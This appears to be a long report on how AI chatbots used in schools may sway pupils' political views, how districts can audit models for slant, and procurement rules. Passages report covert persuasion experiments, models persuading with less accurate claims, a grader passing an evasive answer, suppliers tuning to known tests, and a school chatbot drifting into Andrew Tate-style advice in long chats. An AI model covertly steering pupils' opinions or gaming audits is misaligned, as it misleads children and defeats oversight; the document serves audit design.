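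Pupils who say in surveys that they are sceptical may still not check what they read. Breakstone, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Students' Civic Online Reasoning*, gave 3,446 American high school pupils an internet connection and asked them to judge material they found online. Just over half accepted an anonymous video as strong evidence of voter fraud in the United States. A quick search would have revealed that the footage came from Russia, but almost none of the pupils traced it. The study predates today's chatbots, so it is only indirect evidence of how pupils handle AI answers.

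Checking a model's answers protects pupils better against false statements than against selective emphasis, because a pupil needs a second account to notice what an answer left out.

Many teachers believe that pupils use AI mostly to avoid work. If so, indifference might protect those pupils, because one who pastes a paragraph into a worksheet without reading it will absorb little of its slant. But in the writing experiments, people's views shifted even when they rejected the AI's suggestions, so a pupil who writes an essay around the AI's text may be more open to influence than one who copies it whole.

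### Two pupils in every hundred

Suppose a model's treatment of a contested subject moves, on balance, 2 of every 100 pupils from one opinion to another. In a class of 30, that is an average of 0.6 pupils. If opinion is evenly split, chance alone makes the number on each side vary between classes by about 2.7 pupils (the square root of 30 × 0.5 × 0.5), so no teacher could see the change. Among 10 million pupils, the same shift comes to 200,000 pupils.

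Researchers would also struggle to detect it. They would need about 9,800 pupils in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of telling 52 percent from 50 percent at the usual level of significance. Pupils in the same class tend to have similar opinions, which raises the number needed. If 5 percent of the variation in opinion lies between classes, each group needs about 24,000 pupils, or 800 classes. So if a district compares two of its schools and finds no difference, it has learned almost nothing about an effect of this size.

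Teachers also influence their pupils, but their influences partly cancel out. If 100,000 teachers each moved 2 of their 100 pupils towards their own opinion, and the teachers were evenly and independently divided, the net shift would typically be about 630 pupils in 10 million (2 × √100,000). If one model moved 2 in every 100 pupils in the same direction, the net shift would be 200,000. The difference would be smaller in practice, because real teachers aren't evenly divided and a profession can lean one way, as a textbook can.

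The figure of 2 in 100 is an assumption. It depends on what share of pupils discuss the subject with the model, what share of those change their minds and how much of the change lasts. Because these multiply, the total varies widely with the values assumed for each.

| Scenario (all figures assumed) | Pupils who discuss the subject with the model | Net change among them straight afterwards | Share of the change that lasts | Total among 10 million pupils |
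|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned homework with a deliberately steered model | 50% | 10 in 100 | 40% | 200,000 |
| Assigned homework with a mildly slanted model | 50% | 2 in 100 | 40% | 40,000 |
| Occasional questions to a mildly slanted model | 10% | 2 in 100 | 20% | 4,000 |

Even the last row may be too high, since Aldahoul and colleagues detected no effect from unsteered models. The covert experiment's estimate of 1 percentage point would mean 100,000 people in a population of 10 million. Scaled the same way, its margin of error runs from 160,000 people moved in the opposite direction to 370,000 moved in the intended one.

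### Whether the effect fades

Much of the effect of a single conversation disappears. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), a brief chat made Americans feel warmer towards supporters of the opposing party. Among the 924 of 1,104 participants who returned a week later, only about 21 percent of the effect remained, a steeper fall than in the British result after a month. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), most effects had weakened by the follow-up, and the researchers treat their immediate results as upper bounds on lasting change.

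Some effects last for weeks. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that changes in moral judgements persisted for at least two weeks. In the social media test by Velez and colleagues, about 60 percent of the shift remained after three weeks. Both follow-up periods were short compared with a school year.

Repetition could partly make up for fading. Suppose a pupil discusses a subject with the model once a month, each conversation moves the pupil's opinion by 2 points on a 100-point scale, and 40 percent of the accumulated shift survives until the next conversation. The shift just after each conversation then approaches:

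2 / (1 − 0.4) = 3.3 points

The effect falls back to 1.3 points before the next exposure, so monthly repetition sustains a small effect but doesn't make it large. Even this may overstate what repetition does, because weekly surveys in the covert experiment showed no clear sign that the effect was growing. A class usually spends only a few weeks on the Civil War, so pupils get little repetition of the model's account.

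But most adults in these studies had an opinion to return to once the effect of the conversation wore off. A thirteen-year-old who has never thought about secession may have no such opinion. The first account a child reads might therefore influence them for longer, but nobody has tested this with a school chatbot.

### Teachers, families and other media

Parents, friends, teachers and the videos on their phones surely matter more to most children than a few paragraphs of AI text. The adults in the experiments also had families and phones, so whatever effect remained after a month had lasted despite everything else they heard in that time.

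Evolution is a harder test, because some families reject what the school teaches. They could contradict the lessons at home, yet the lessons' effect was still measurable in adulthood. Because families differ, they pull individual children away from the school's account without necessarily removing its average effect. This supports the concern about a common source, though the evidence comes from a curriculum, not a chatbot.

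Existing loyalties make people somewhat harder to persuade. In the experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues, people changed their views less when the model argued against their own party. Children of strongly political parents may react the same way, in which case the model would have the most influence on subjects their families never discuss.

Teachers can respond to a chatbot's slant most directly, by reading its answer with the class and asking what it leaves out. In a written argument, though, a teacher might be less persuasive than the chatbot. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, selected persuaders and elite debaters, including four world champions. But teachers know their pupils and can talk to them face to face, advantages that the people in that study didn't have. To respond, teachers need to know what the chatbot told the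 class, but they rarely see those conversations.

### When the model is right

A persuasive model can also correct a pupil's false belief. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, asked 2,144 Americans to discuss an economic belief that most academic economists reject with ChatGPT, which was instructed to change their minds while staying truthful. Immediately after three rounds of conversation, people who had not been warned about bias had moved an average of 1.2 points towards the economists' view on a scale from 0 to 4, and 34 percent had given up the belief entirely. Velez and colleagues cite nine trials in which belief in conspiracy theories fell by an average of 0.45 standard deviations.

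A pupil who has heard that the Civil War had little to do with slavery could get similar help from a school chatbot in the evening, when no teacher is available. Attempts to protect pupils from influence can weaken this benefit. When DiGiuseppe and Robison told people that ChatGPT was biased against their party, the chatbot's correction lost up to 28 percent of its effect, and people who got the stronger version of the message argued back more. A similar notice on every school laptop could make accurate answers less persuasive. The warning that Orchinik and Rand tested didn't significantly reduce people's general trust in AI, but they didn't test whether it weakened accurate corrections.

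A model can also be convincing when it is wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models persuaded people most when they filled their replies with factual claims. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to argue this way, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. A pupil who trusts answers more when they contain many factual claims would put the most trust in some of the least accurate ones.

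It can also be hard to separate correcting a mistake from making a value choice. ChatGPT tried to correct beliefs about the benefits of rent control, among others. Economists can estimate how rent control affects the supply of housing, but a tenant may still support it because they want to stay in their neighbourhood. If a school's chatbot treats that support as a mistake, pupils may learn some sound economics and also pick up a view about whose interests housing policy should serve.

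## How to test what a model tells pupils

A school board that wants to know whether its chatbot treats support for rent control as a mistake would learn very little from asking it once, because the answer may change when the question is repeated. For Common Sense Media's *Google Search* (2026), the July assessment of Google's AI features, testers used 278 history prompts, and 43 percent of the repeated, identical queries produced answers that differed materially in accuracy, depth or perspective. When asked who created the first accurate world map, AI Overviews focused on European cartographers in one run and named a wider range of people in another.

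An audit is a structured test of a model's behaviour by someone other than the team that built it. Auditors collect a large number of replies instead of relying on one, and decide beforehand how to judge them. Many governments approve textbooks, but *TEAS* (2026), a proposed standard for educational AI, notes that AI has no equivalent process. It also argues that commercial secrecy prevents schools from auditing these models meaningfully. A district can't inspect a model's training, so the argument is right about that, but a district, a state or an independent body can still put 2,000 questions to Gemini and score the answers.

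### Choosing and wording the questions

The auditors first list the contested subjects that the curriculum requires. People with different politics should nominate topics, and the auditors should finish the list before they see any answers, so that nobody can pick the topics on which the model looks worst. A ready-made national list will miss local disputes. In *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), educators in Hawai'i helped design their own tools for checking AI for bias. They might put the 1893 overthrow of the Hawaiian kingdom near the top of a list, while auditors in Washington might not think of it.

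The list also needs some questions with settled answers, such as whether the seceding states mentioned slavery in their declarations. Without them, a model could do well by being balanced about everything.

For each contested topic, the auditors write mirrored prompts, which make the same request for opposing positions. For example, one prompt asks for a speech in favour of keeping the town's Confederate statue, and the other asks for a speech in favour of removing it. The two prompts have the same length, tone and spelling mistakes. The auditors also label each position in advance, for example as left or right in national politics, so that they can add up results across many topics. Some local disputes won't fit either label, and the auditors should report those separately.

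Test prompts should resemble what pupils actually write. *Safe-Child-LLM* (2025), a test of how models respond to children and teenagers, notes that safety benchmarks often use extreme or politically sensitive prompts that minors are unlikely to write. Political tests can have the same weakness. One of OpenAI's prompts begins "Our country is being invaded". A pupil doing homework is more likely to type "3 reasons for a border wall pls". The simplest remedy is to have pupils write the prompts, with several wordings for each topic.

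Mirrored prompts can miss bias in a model's conclusions, so the auditors should also ask the model what the town should do and score which side its answer favors.

### Testing through a pupil's account

A district can test a model through an account for an imaginary pupil, with the same age setting, system prompt and web filter that its real pupils have. Testing the bare model could give quite different results. On KORA, a public benchmark of child safety, every model improved when told that it was talking to a child of a particular age, by 26 points on average (Herlin, *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety*). Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, tested models on questions from children aged 7 to 11 and found that even wording that hinted a child was speaking raised scores by 8.6 to 46.8 percent. Both results concern safety, and it is unclear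 whether political answers change as much.

An account's history may also matter. Testers for Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026, discussed suicide, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no parent account received an alert. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of such conversations. According to Fried's *Not safe for kids* (2026), OpenAI replied that much of this testing took place before the parent and teen accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours.

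Auditors can avoid that argument by opening the accounts weeks ahead. They should also record the settings, date, location and full text of every answer. Location matters most for products that search the web. Common Sense Media ran its July tests from the San Francisco Bay Area, and the answers named Bay Area universities and treatment programmes.

Testers should run some of the prompts through a teacher's account, because a pupil's account doesn't show what reaches pupils through worksheets that teachers make with the model. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) of Gemini for schools describes a Gemini-written lesson on the California missions that took the Spanish colonisers' perspective and included too little about Indigenous people's experiences. In a review of AI tools for teachers, Common Sense Media called such material an "invisible influencer" on pupils.

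### Repeating, scoring and retesting

The auditors enter each prompt several times, each time in a new conversation, to measure how often a given kind of reply appears. If the model adds a warning about hurtful views to the speech for keeping the statue in four runs out of ten, and never to the speech for removing it, then roughly 40 percent of the pupils who ask for the first speech will see the warning.

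A panel then scores the answers. It should include people from across the political spectrum and teachers who know what a thirteen-year-old can follow. They read the answers in random order, without knowing which company's model wrote them. A yes-or-no question works well, such as "Does this make the full case the pupil asked for?" Andrew Hall, who worked on a study in which 10,007 Americans compared models' answers, told Stanford Graduate School of Business that measuring users' perceptions offers policymakers "a way to start evaluating bias". But perceptions are a poor guide to facts, so historians should mark the answers to questions of settled fact.

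Finally, the auditors retest whenever the supplier updates the product, as Common Sense Media did for its October assessment. Its testers ran a full set of prompts on ChatGPT in July and early August, then ran the same prompts again on the same kinds of accounts after OpenAI launched its teen mode on 18 August. They could therefore report that some protections had got worse. Herlin reports that newer models can also score lower on KORA's benchmark, where GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 both did worse than GPT-5.2.

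A rating can mislead if nobody renews it. Common Sense Media's *Khanmigo* (2024) rated Khan Academy's tutor, which runs on OpenAI's models, as low risk in August 2024. OpenAI has released several generations of models since then. Suppliers also change their models without announcing it, so a district could ask the tutor the same few questions every week and run the full audit when the answers change.

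### How many answers an audit needs

Suppose the panel would pass 55 percent of all the answers a model could write for one side and 45 percent for the other. The auditors see only a sample, where chance alone can produce a gap, so they have to choose how often they are willing to be wrong.

The significance level, here 5 percent, is the chance of announcing a difference when the model treats both sides equally. Power, here 80 percent, is the chance of detecting a 10-point difference that really exists. The number of answers needed for each side is then approximately:

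n = 2 × p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here p is the average pass rate (0.5) and d is the difference to detect (0.10). The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve for a 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power. Each side therefore needs 2 × 0.25 × 7.84 / 0.01 = 392 answers.

This assumes independent answers, meaning that the score of one gives no clue to the score of another. Five paraphrases of the statue request don't meet that condition, because a model that writes a feeble speech for one wording will probably write a feeble speech for the next. Suppose the scores within a topic have a correlation of 0.5, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means they always match. The design effect is the factor by which the sample has to grow to make up for this:

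design effect = 1 + (paraphrases − 1) × correlation = 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3

The audit now needs about 1,180 answers per side, which at five per topic means about 235 topics.

| Paraphrases per topic | Design effect | Answers needed per side | Topics needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 392 | 392 |
| 5 | 3 | 1,176 | 235 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 2,156 | 216 |
| 20 | 10.5 | 4,116 | 206 |

Going from five paraphrases to twenty more than triples the work but reduces the number of topics needed by only 29. At this correlation, auditors need at least 196 topics, however many paraphrases they write. Repeating an identical prompt probably helps even less, because the answers tend to be more alike.

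Finding 235 contested topics is hard. One history course might contain 40. An audit of that course, with five paraphrases per topic, could reliably detect only gaps of about 24 points or more. Most audits would have to combine topics from history, civics, economics, biology and literature across several grades.

Mirrored prompts can reduce the number of topics an audit needs, because auditors can compare the answers for both sides within each topic. If the model writes weakly about some subjects whichever side it argues, the two sides' scores rise and fall together. With a correlation of 0.5 between the sides' topic averages, about 118 topics would be enough. But if the model favours the left on some topics and the right on others, the correlation is negative and the audit needs more than 235. A pilot with 30 topics would give a rough idea of which case applies.

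### Who could afford it

The costs below are assumptions. Writing the prompts takes a teacher one hour per topic at $50 an hour, or $11,750 for 235 topics. Someone spends two minutes entering each of the 2,352 prompts and saving the answer, and three panel members each spend three minutes scoring each answer. At $25 an hour, entering and scoring add about $10,800. The first audit costs about $22,500 and each retest $10,800, so a year with three retests comes to roughly $55,000, not including pay for whoever manages the project and analyses the results.

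The audit would cost the example district of 50,000 pupils $1.10 per pupil. A district with 1,500 pupils would pay about $37 per pupil, which is hard to justify for a chatbot. Small districts would need a state education department or a cooperative like the Dutch SIVON to run the audit for them. One audit could serve every district that uses the same product with the same settings, and a district with its own system prompt could add a smaller check.

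An independent body could test models for the whole country, but it would need funding. Common Sense Media's testing institute takes money from philanthropy and from industry, including the makers of some products it tests. According to Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments*, companies see the findings before publication and can correct facts, but they can't approve or edit the report. A school board may accept that arrangement and still prefer an auditor that takes no industry money.

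### What existing tests leave out

OpenAI and Anthropic have published the most detailed procedures for measuring political bias. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses five prompts for each topic, with wording that runs from emotionally charged liberal to neutral to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking, one of OpenAI's own models, graded the answers. Bias was slight on neutral prompts and moderate on charged ones, and charged liberal prompts reduced objectivity the most.

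The five prompts on a topic differ in what they ask as well as in their political slant. On family values, the neutral prompt asks whether young mothers are happy, while one of the conservative prompts asks why the media opposes having children young. Differences between the answers may therefore partly reflect differences between the questions. OpenAI also left out answers that rely on web search, so the test can't detect slant from the web pages a model reads.

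Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses mirrored prompts. Anthropic compared how well each model served the two sides, and counted how often it acknowledged opposing views and how often it refused. Claude, Grok and Llama ran with system prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without them, so the scores are not a sound comparison of school chatbots. Anthropic also notes that it tested only single replies to short prompts, mostly about American politics, and that results may vary from run to run. It has published the prompts and the grader's instructions, which a district could reuse through its own accounts.

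Common Sense Media came closest to testing the version pupils use. For its January 2026 assessment, testers used the school edition of Gemini through accounts marked as under 18. They found that a sixth grader and a high school senior got the same answers, written on average at an eleventh-grade reading level. The report criticises the product in six areas, including mental health and administrators' controls, but political balance isn't one of them. The July and October assessments used children's consumer accounts.

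In its July assessment, Common Sense Media rated 92 percent of the AI history answers adequate or better but found that they usually followed the dominant account. Of the answers to 36 queries about Rosalind Franklin's part in discovering the structure of DNA, only one named systemic reasons why she didn't get the credit. Marking the others down for omitting those reasons is a value choice, and some historians of science might make a different one. An audit of emphasis always measures answers against somebody's idea of a good answer, so auditors should publish theirs.

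KORA has also tested finished products. For *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most*, one AI posed as a child in 11 apps and another graded the conversations. The grader failed 47 percent of the 1,144 conversations, though apps built for school did better than companions and general assistants. KORA used each app's real interface with its default settings, which is what most children would get. But it held only four conversations per risk in each app, so one odd conversation is a quarter of the evidence on that risk in that app.

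Most academic benchmarks test the model directly rather than through the product. *SproutBench* (Xing, Wei and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 47 models for risks to children from infancy to 18, and *CAREBench* (2026) covers dangers such as grooming and self-harm. A model that handles all these serious risks well may still write a better speech for one side of the statue dispute. None of these companies or researchers ran mirrored political prompts through a school account, so nobody has published a measurement of slant in the version pupils use at school.

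### How an audit can go wrong

A panel can share the model's slant. If every member teaches at the same university, an answer that leans their way may seem fair to all of them. Recruiting a balanced panel helps, and so does publishing each political group's scores separately. Suppose left-leaning members find a gap of 2 points and right-leaning members find a gap of 18. The disagreement between the groups is more important than the average of 10.

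Using an AI grader would remove most of the scoring cost, but the grader may give higher scores to answers that resemble its own. Anthropic checked for this by comparing graders. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92 percent of their judgments of even-handedness, while human graders in a similar test agreed on 85 percent. Models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes, though, so high agreement doesn't show that the judgments are right.

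Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that when the two graders disagreed, GPT-5 had sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed although one of them, while sounding helpful and neutral, didn't do what the prompt asked. A school audit has to catch this kind of evasion. Auditors who use AI graders should therefore choose them from at least two companies, excluding the maker of the model being tested, and have the human panel score a random tenth of the answers as a check.

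Tests with single prompts also miss what happens in long conversations. When Arif and colleagues simulated longer chats with a child, the quality of the answers fell by as much as 0.959 points on a five-point scale. Common Sense Media found that in long conversations Gemini for schools would discuss ideologies it rejected in short ones. In one middle-school scenario it gave advice in the style of Andrew Tate, an influencer known for his misogyny. To test whether answers drift, auditors can script two conversations, with a simulated pupil arguing for the statue in one and against it in the other, and ask the same question at the first, tenth and twentieth message. One limitation, which KORA acknowledges in its own work, is that an AI playing a child may not talk like one.

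Tests can miss personalised answers because a test account lacks a real pupil's history. Auditors can build different histories on otherwise identical accounts, for example by asking about gun rights on one for a month and gun control on the other, and then put the same questions to both. This would show whether the product adapts its political answers to the pupil, though it can't cover every history that real pupils have.

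Suppliers can obstruct an audit by forbidding bulk testing or publication in their terms of use. A district can prevent this only by securing test access in its contract. Suppliers can also tune a product to questions they know. KORA describes how the developer Pebble revised its system prompt and reran the public benchmark to check the changes. KORA encourages this, and it probably made the product safer. But once a developer has used a test to adjust its product, a high score is weaker evidence about how the product handles other questions. Before the July report came out, Google told Common Sense Media that it had made changes to address some of the prompts, but the testers hadn't checked those changes when they published.

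Keeping most of the questions secret and replacing some of them in every round guards against a supplier tuning its model to the test. If the gap between the two sides shrinks from 10 points to 2 on published questions but stays at 10 on new ones, the supplier has improved the model's answers to the published questions without fixing the underlying problem.

Keeping test questions secret makes disputed results harder to settle. Google told Education Week (2026) that it couldn't replicate many of Common Sense Media's findings. Some failures to replicate are inevitable because models often answer the same question differently. Auditors should therefore report how often each type of answer occurs over many runs, rather than single striking replies, and publish the full transcripts for each question once they stop using it.

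### Reading pupils' own conversations

Logs of real conversations would solve several of these problems because they contain pupils' actual wording, long conversations and the personalised answers pupils got. OpenAI has used such records to answer criticism of its crisis referrals, citing larger-scale data on how often under-18s saw hotline information, but outsiders can't examine that data. For this reason, Herlin asks AI companies to share anonymised usage data with researchers.

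Some districts can already read what a model tells pupils without asking the company for anything. Google keeps transcripts of pupils' conversations with Gemini for schools, and the district's administrators can read them, though teachers without administrator rights can't.

Pupils could lose a lot of privacy. They tell chatbots about their health, their parents' arguments and whom they fancy. An audit of political slant would also single out conversations in which children say what they think about abortion or immigration, and few parents would want a public body to keep a file of those. Removing names offers limited protection. Ten of the 11 apps in KORA's test accepted a child's full name, address and school routine without cautioning them, so such details can appear anywhere in the text. In a small town, a mention of a father's arrest may identify the pupil.

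A district can learn much of what it needs from a small random sample of conversations. If contested subjects come up in about 3 percent of conversations, a sample of 1,000 would estimate that share to within about 1 percentage point. In a district of 50,000 pupils, the sample would include conversations from at most 2 percent of pupils. Software on the district's own system could do the counting, so that staff see only totals and not the text. It could also withhold any total based on fewer than ten pupils.

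To get realistic prompts, the auditors could ask older pupils and the parents of younger ones to donate conversations with the model, then reword the questions and ask them from a test account. Volunteers won't be typical, and they will leave out conversations that embarrass them. That matters less when the auditors take only questions from the donated conversations and the panel scores the answers given to the test account.

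A district should bar staff from using any text it collects to discipline pupils, and should delete that text after a fixed period. Pupils who expect a teacher to read every message can take awkward questions to an app on their phones instead, and the logs would then give the district a false picture of what its pupils ask.

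## What procurement rules can require

A district is most likely to secure test access, or any other promise from a supplier, before it signs a contract, while the company still wants the sale. Schools have a purchasing process that lets them set terms at that stage, but AI often reaches pupils without going through it.

### How a purchase works and how AI gets round it

A district normally begins a purchase with a need, such as reading scores that have stopped rising, and describes it in a tender, a public invitation to companies to make offers. Staff score the offers, the school board approves a contract, and the district decides at renewal whether to continue. Someone could ask at any stage how the product handles contested subjects, but the usual checks don't cover this. According to States Newsroom's *Schools spend billions on AI* (2026), suppliers generally sign a data agreement, fill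 in a security questionnaire and go through legal, privacy and security reviews.

The August 2026 report found officials overwhelmed by the choice of AI products. Carol Birks, the superintendent in Allentown, Pennsylvania, complained that each district bears the whole burden of judging them. According to an industry report, the average district has 3,001 digital tools available. Reviewing each one for ten hours would take 15 staff a year. Pupils and teachers used only four of the tools on average, so dropping unused tools would remove most of the work.

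Free products often don't require a tender, because the duty to hold one usually depends on price. In the EU, the common tendering rules for local authorities apply to most goods and services contracts worth €216,000 or more. At an assumed €4 per pupil per year, a chatbot would cost a municipality with 10,000 pupils €160,000 over four years, which is below the threshold, and a free one would never reach it.

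AI also arrives inside software the district has already bought. MOREnet's *Regulating AI in Education* (2025), a set of training slides, lists AI added to existing school software "without notice" as a challenge for schools. The Markup's *California's two biggest school districts botched AI deals* (2024) reports that San Diego board members approved a publisher's contract without realising that it included an AI tool for suggesting grades.

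Teachers also sign up for tools on their own. A teacher who finds an AI tutor on Sunday can accept the company's terms with a click and have a class using it on Monday. Chicago's school district has blocked unapproved AI products from its network since December 2025.

A district could close most of these gaps by reviewing products based on what they do instead of what they cost. Anything that writes text for pupils would need approval, including an existing program that gains the ability through an update. Sumner County, Tennessee, offers a manageable way to review products. It tried an AI reading tool for five days in one sixth-grade classroom, then in half of its sixth-grade classrooms, before deciding to keep it.

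### The collapse of AllHere

Los Angeles held a tender for its chatbot, which the district has called "rigorous and competitive" (LAist, *Communities demand transparency after Ed, LAUSD's AI chatbot, fails*). In June 2023 the school board approved a contract worth up to $6.2 million with AllHere, a small Boston company, to build "Ed", a cartoon sun that was meant to answer pupils' and parents' questions about grades, assignments and school services. The district launched Ed on 20 March 2024 and switched it off on 14 June, when AllHere sent most of its staff home because it had run out of money. A district official said nobody at the district had suspected trouble before that day (Los Angeles Times, *LAUSD shelves its hyped AI chatbot to help students*, 2024).

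AllHere filed for bankruptcy that September. Prosecutors later charged its founder, Joanna Smith-Griffin, with defrauding investors, and she pleaded not guilty. Experts who spoke to Education Week (2024) blamed the district for failing to define the problem Ed was meant to solve, choosing an inexperienced supplier and setting too ambitious a timetable.

The district's selection of AllHere is also in question. In *AllHere Set Meeting With LAUSD Leaders Months Before Landing $6.2M Chatbot Deal*, Keierleber and Moore (2026) report obtaining a calendar invitation for AllHere's founder to meet district officials five months before the board's vote, but they could not confirm that the meeting took place. The FBI searched the superintendent's home and office in February 2026, and he resigned in June. He has denied wrongdoing, and prosecutors had not charged him with any crime when Peetz Stephens,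 Prothero and Vilcarino (2026) reported his resignation in *Lessons Learned About Bold Tech Initiatives From the LAUSD Chief's Departure*.

The district limited its loss by not paying the full price up front. It had spent $3 million when it stopped payments, though equal instalments over the five-year contract would have come to only about $1.2 million by then. Building software costs most at the start, so it was reasonable to pay somewhat more early on. Pupils could still reach their records and assignments through the Ed website, because that information came from the district. They lost the chatbot, and the district lost the human moderators AllHere had supplied to oversee it.

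Chris Whiteley, a former engineering director at AllHere, alleged that the company shared pupils' personal information unnecessarily with other firms and sent seven of every eight requests through overseas servers. The district said this would have broken the contract, and AllHere denied it. Whiteley also said he had warned district officials and heard nothing back. A data clause achieves little if no one checks whether the supplier obeys it. The superintendent promised a task force that would report in about three months (Los Angeles Times' *Carvalho, who unplugged school AI chatbot, wants task force* (2024)). Nineteen months later, Keierleber and Moore could not find any published findings.

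Google is very unlikely to go bankrupt halfway through a school contract, but it can change its product for every district at once. A start-up, by contrast, may accept every clause a district proposes because it needs the sale, then be unable to honour any of them. After AllHere abandoned a separate contract in Miami-Dade, that district moved to bar it from new business for three years, but such a ban has little effect on a bankrupt company.

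### European and English rules

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the official list as amended in July 2026. In education, the list covers AI intended to decide admissions, evaluate learning outcomes, assess what level of education someone should receive, or detect cheating in tests. A tutor that only answers questions is almost certainly not on the list.

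The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) excludes tutors that adjust difficulty and give feedback from the entry on learning outcomes. The entry includes outcomes "used to steer the learning process", which seems to describe a program that detects a pupil's trouble with fractions and sets easier exercises. But the Commission interprets the entry as covering only systems that contribute to a grade, a qualification or a similar decision about the pupil's future. The entry therefore covers a learning assistant if teachers are meant to use its end-of-unit reports when they decide grades.

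Under the Act, anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the supplier's duties. A school that starts using an ordinary AI tutor's reports for grading might therefore become responsible for far more than it expected. The guidelines are still a draft, and EU courts have the final say. The high-risk duties aren't in force yet. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* confirms that this summer's amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on this list.

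The EU's Data Act helps schools more directly, because it gives customers of cloud services a right to switch. It has applied since 12 September 2025 and covers software that customers use online, which should include school packages and hosted tutors. The supplier can require at most two months' notice. It then normally has 30 days to complete the switch, and must give reasonable help and allow the customer at least another 30 days to retrieve its data. From 12 January 2027 suppliers can no longer charge for the switching process.

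The ban on switching charges doesn't cover penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early. Suppliers can also withhold trade secrets, which might include the profile a tutor has built of a pupil's weaknesses. The Act also doesn't cover retraining. In the earlier example of a 50,000-pupil district, halving the cost of moving accounts and files would cut the total only from $3.1 million to $2.6 million.

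England relies on guidance. The Department for Education published safety expectations for generative AI products in January 2025 and reissued them a year later as standards, adding sections on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation. The standards are mainly for suppliers, who are supposed to test new versions of a model before releasing them to schools. A supplier that ignores the standards doesn't automatically break the law, but a school can refuse to buy from it.

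The standards concentrate on safety and leave political balance largely to older law. The Education Act 1996 forbids the promotion of partisan political views in teaching at state-maintained schools. It also requires those responsible to take reasonable steps to give pupils a balanced account of political issues. Parliament wrote this with teachers in mind, but an English school whose chatbot writes much weaker speeches for one side of a political dispute could be failing in its own duty, so it has good reason to ask the supplier for evidence of balance before signing a contract.

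### State rules in the United States

American states have produced more advice than law on buying AI. By March 2026 at least 28 had published AI guidance for schools, and legislators in 31 states were considering more than 130 bills, according to the Education Commission of the States. Pennsylvania's *Rigorous Evaluation of AI Tools* advises schools to limit the data a tool collects, keep a human reviewer and look for evidence that pupils learn more. Ohio required every district to adopt an AI policy by July 2026, but a policy doesn't bind a supplier until its terms appear in a contract.

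The firmest state rules predate chatbots and concern pupils' data. California, for instance, requires school technology contracts to state that pupil records remain the district's property and under its control. Such a law doesn't cover what a model teaches, so a company can comply fully and still change what its model tells pupils about the Civil War overnight.

Some large districts have added their own rules. New York City requires suppliers to disclose what their AI tools can do and forbids them to train models on pupils' data. Smaller districts usually have to borrow terms written by others. GovTech's *Montana School Boards Gradually Adopt AI Guidelines* (2026) reports that districts in and around Missoula, Montana, have been adapting standard AI policy language from the state's school boards association.

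### When the buyer writes in values

The federal government has written values into its contracts. Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed in July 2025, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Models must be "truth-seeking," which means they answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and acknowledge uncertainty. They must also be "ideologically neutral," which means they are nonpartisan tools and their developers don't deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 on putting these requirements into contracts. Agencies must obtain at least the supplier's usage policy, a description of the model, guidance for users and a way for users to report bad answers.

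The order doesn't bind states or districts. It should apply if a federal agency buys a chatbot for schools it runs, such as those for military families. It could also affect other pupils if a company found it easier to change its model for everybody than to maintain a separate federal version. It is unclear whether any company has done so.

Most school boards could support both principles in general terms, but the order also gives specifics. It uses diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma, lists "systemic racism" and "unconscious bias" among the offending concepts, and names no conservative equivalent. Common Sense Media wanted answers about Rosalind Franklin to include systemic reasons, but a federal reviewer might object to an answer that attributed her treatment to unconscious bias. Both reviewers could sincerely believe they were asking for an unbiased answer.

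A buyer who demands neutrality therefore makes a value choice too, and the next administration may define neutrality differently. There is still a case for letting elected bodies make that choice. School boards and states already do so when they select textbooks, and voters can remove those officials, whereas parents have no vote over the team that writes a company's behaviour specification.

A district that wants to hold a supplier to even-handedness would do better with a measurable promise, such as a maximum gap between a model's scores when it argues for opposing sides. The education consultancy Bellwether (2026) recommends that state agencies consider contracts with measures of success agreed in advance. A district could make part of the payment depend on keeping the gap below the agreed maximum.

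Suppose an audit scores 392 independent answers for each side, and the contract treats any gap above 5 points as a breach. A perfectly even-handed model will fail about one audit in six by chance. With a 7-point threshold, it will fail one in twenty, but with four audits a year it would still have nearly a one-in-five chance of failing at least once. The contract should therefore require a second audit with new questions before the district withholds any money.

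### Proposed guardrails and ready-made contracts

In June 2026 the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, proposed that states set common rules for school AI purchases. Federation of American Scientists' *Prioritize Student Safety in K-12 Education By Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails* has six recommendations:

- statewide purchasing rules, with standard contract clauses
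- a published impact assessment before a district uses a high-risk system
- a ban or strict limits on predictive policing tools in schools
- continued monitoring, with yearly public reports
- technical help for districts and an optional list of approved suppliers
- training for superintendents and other senior officials

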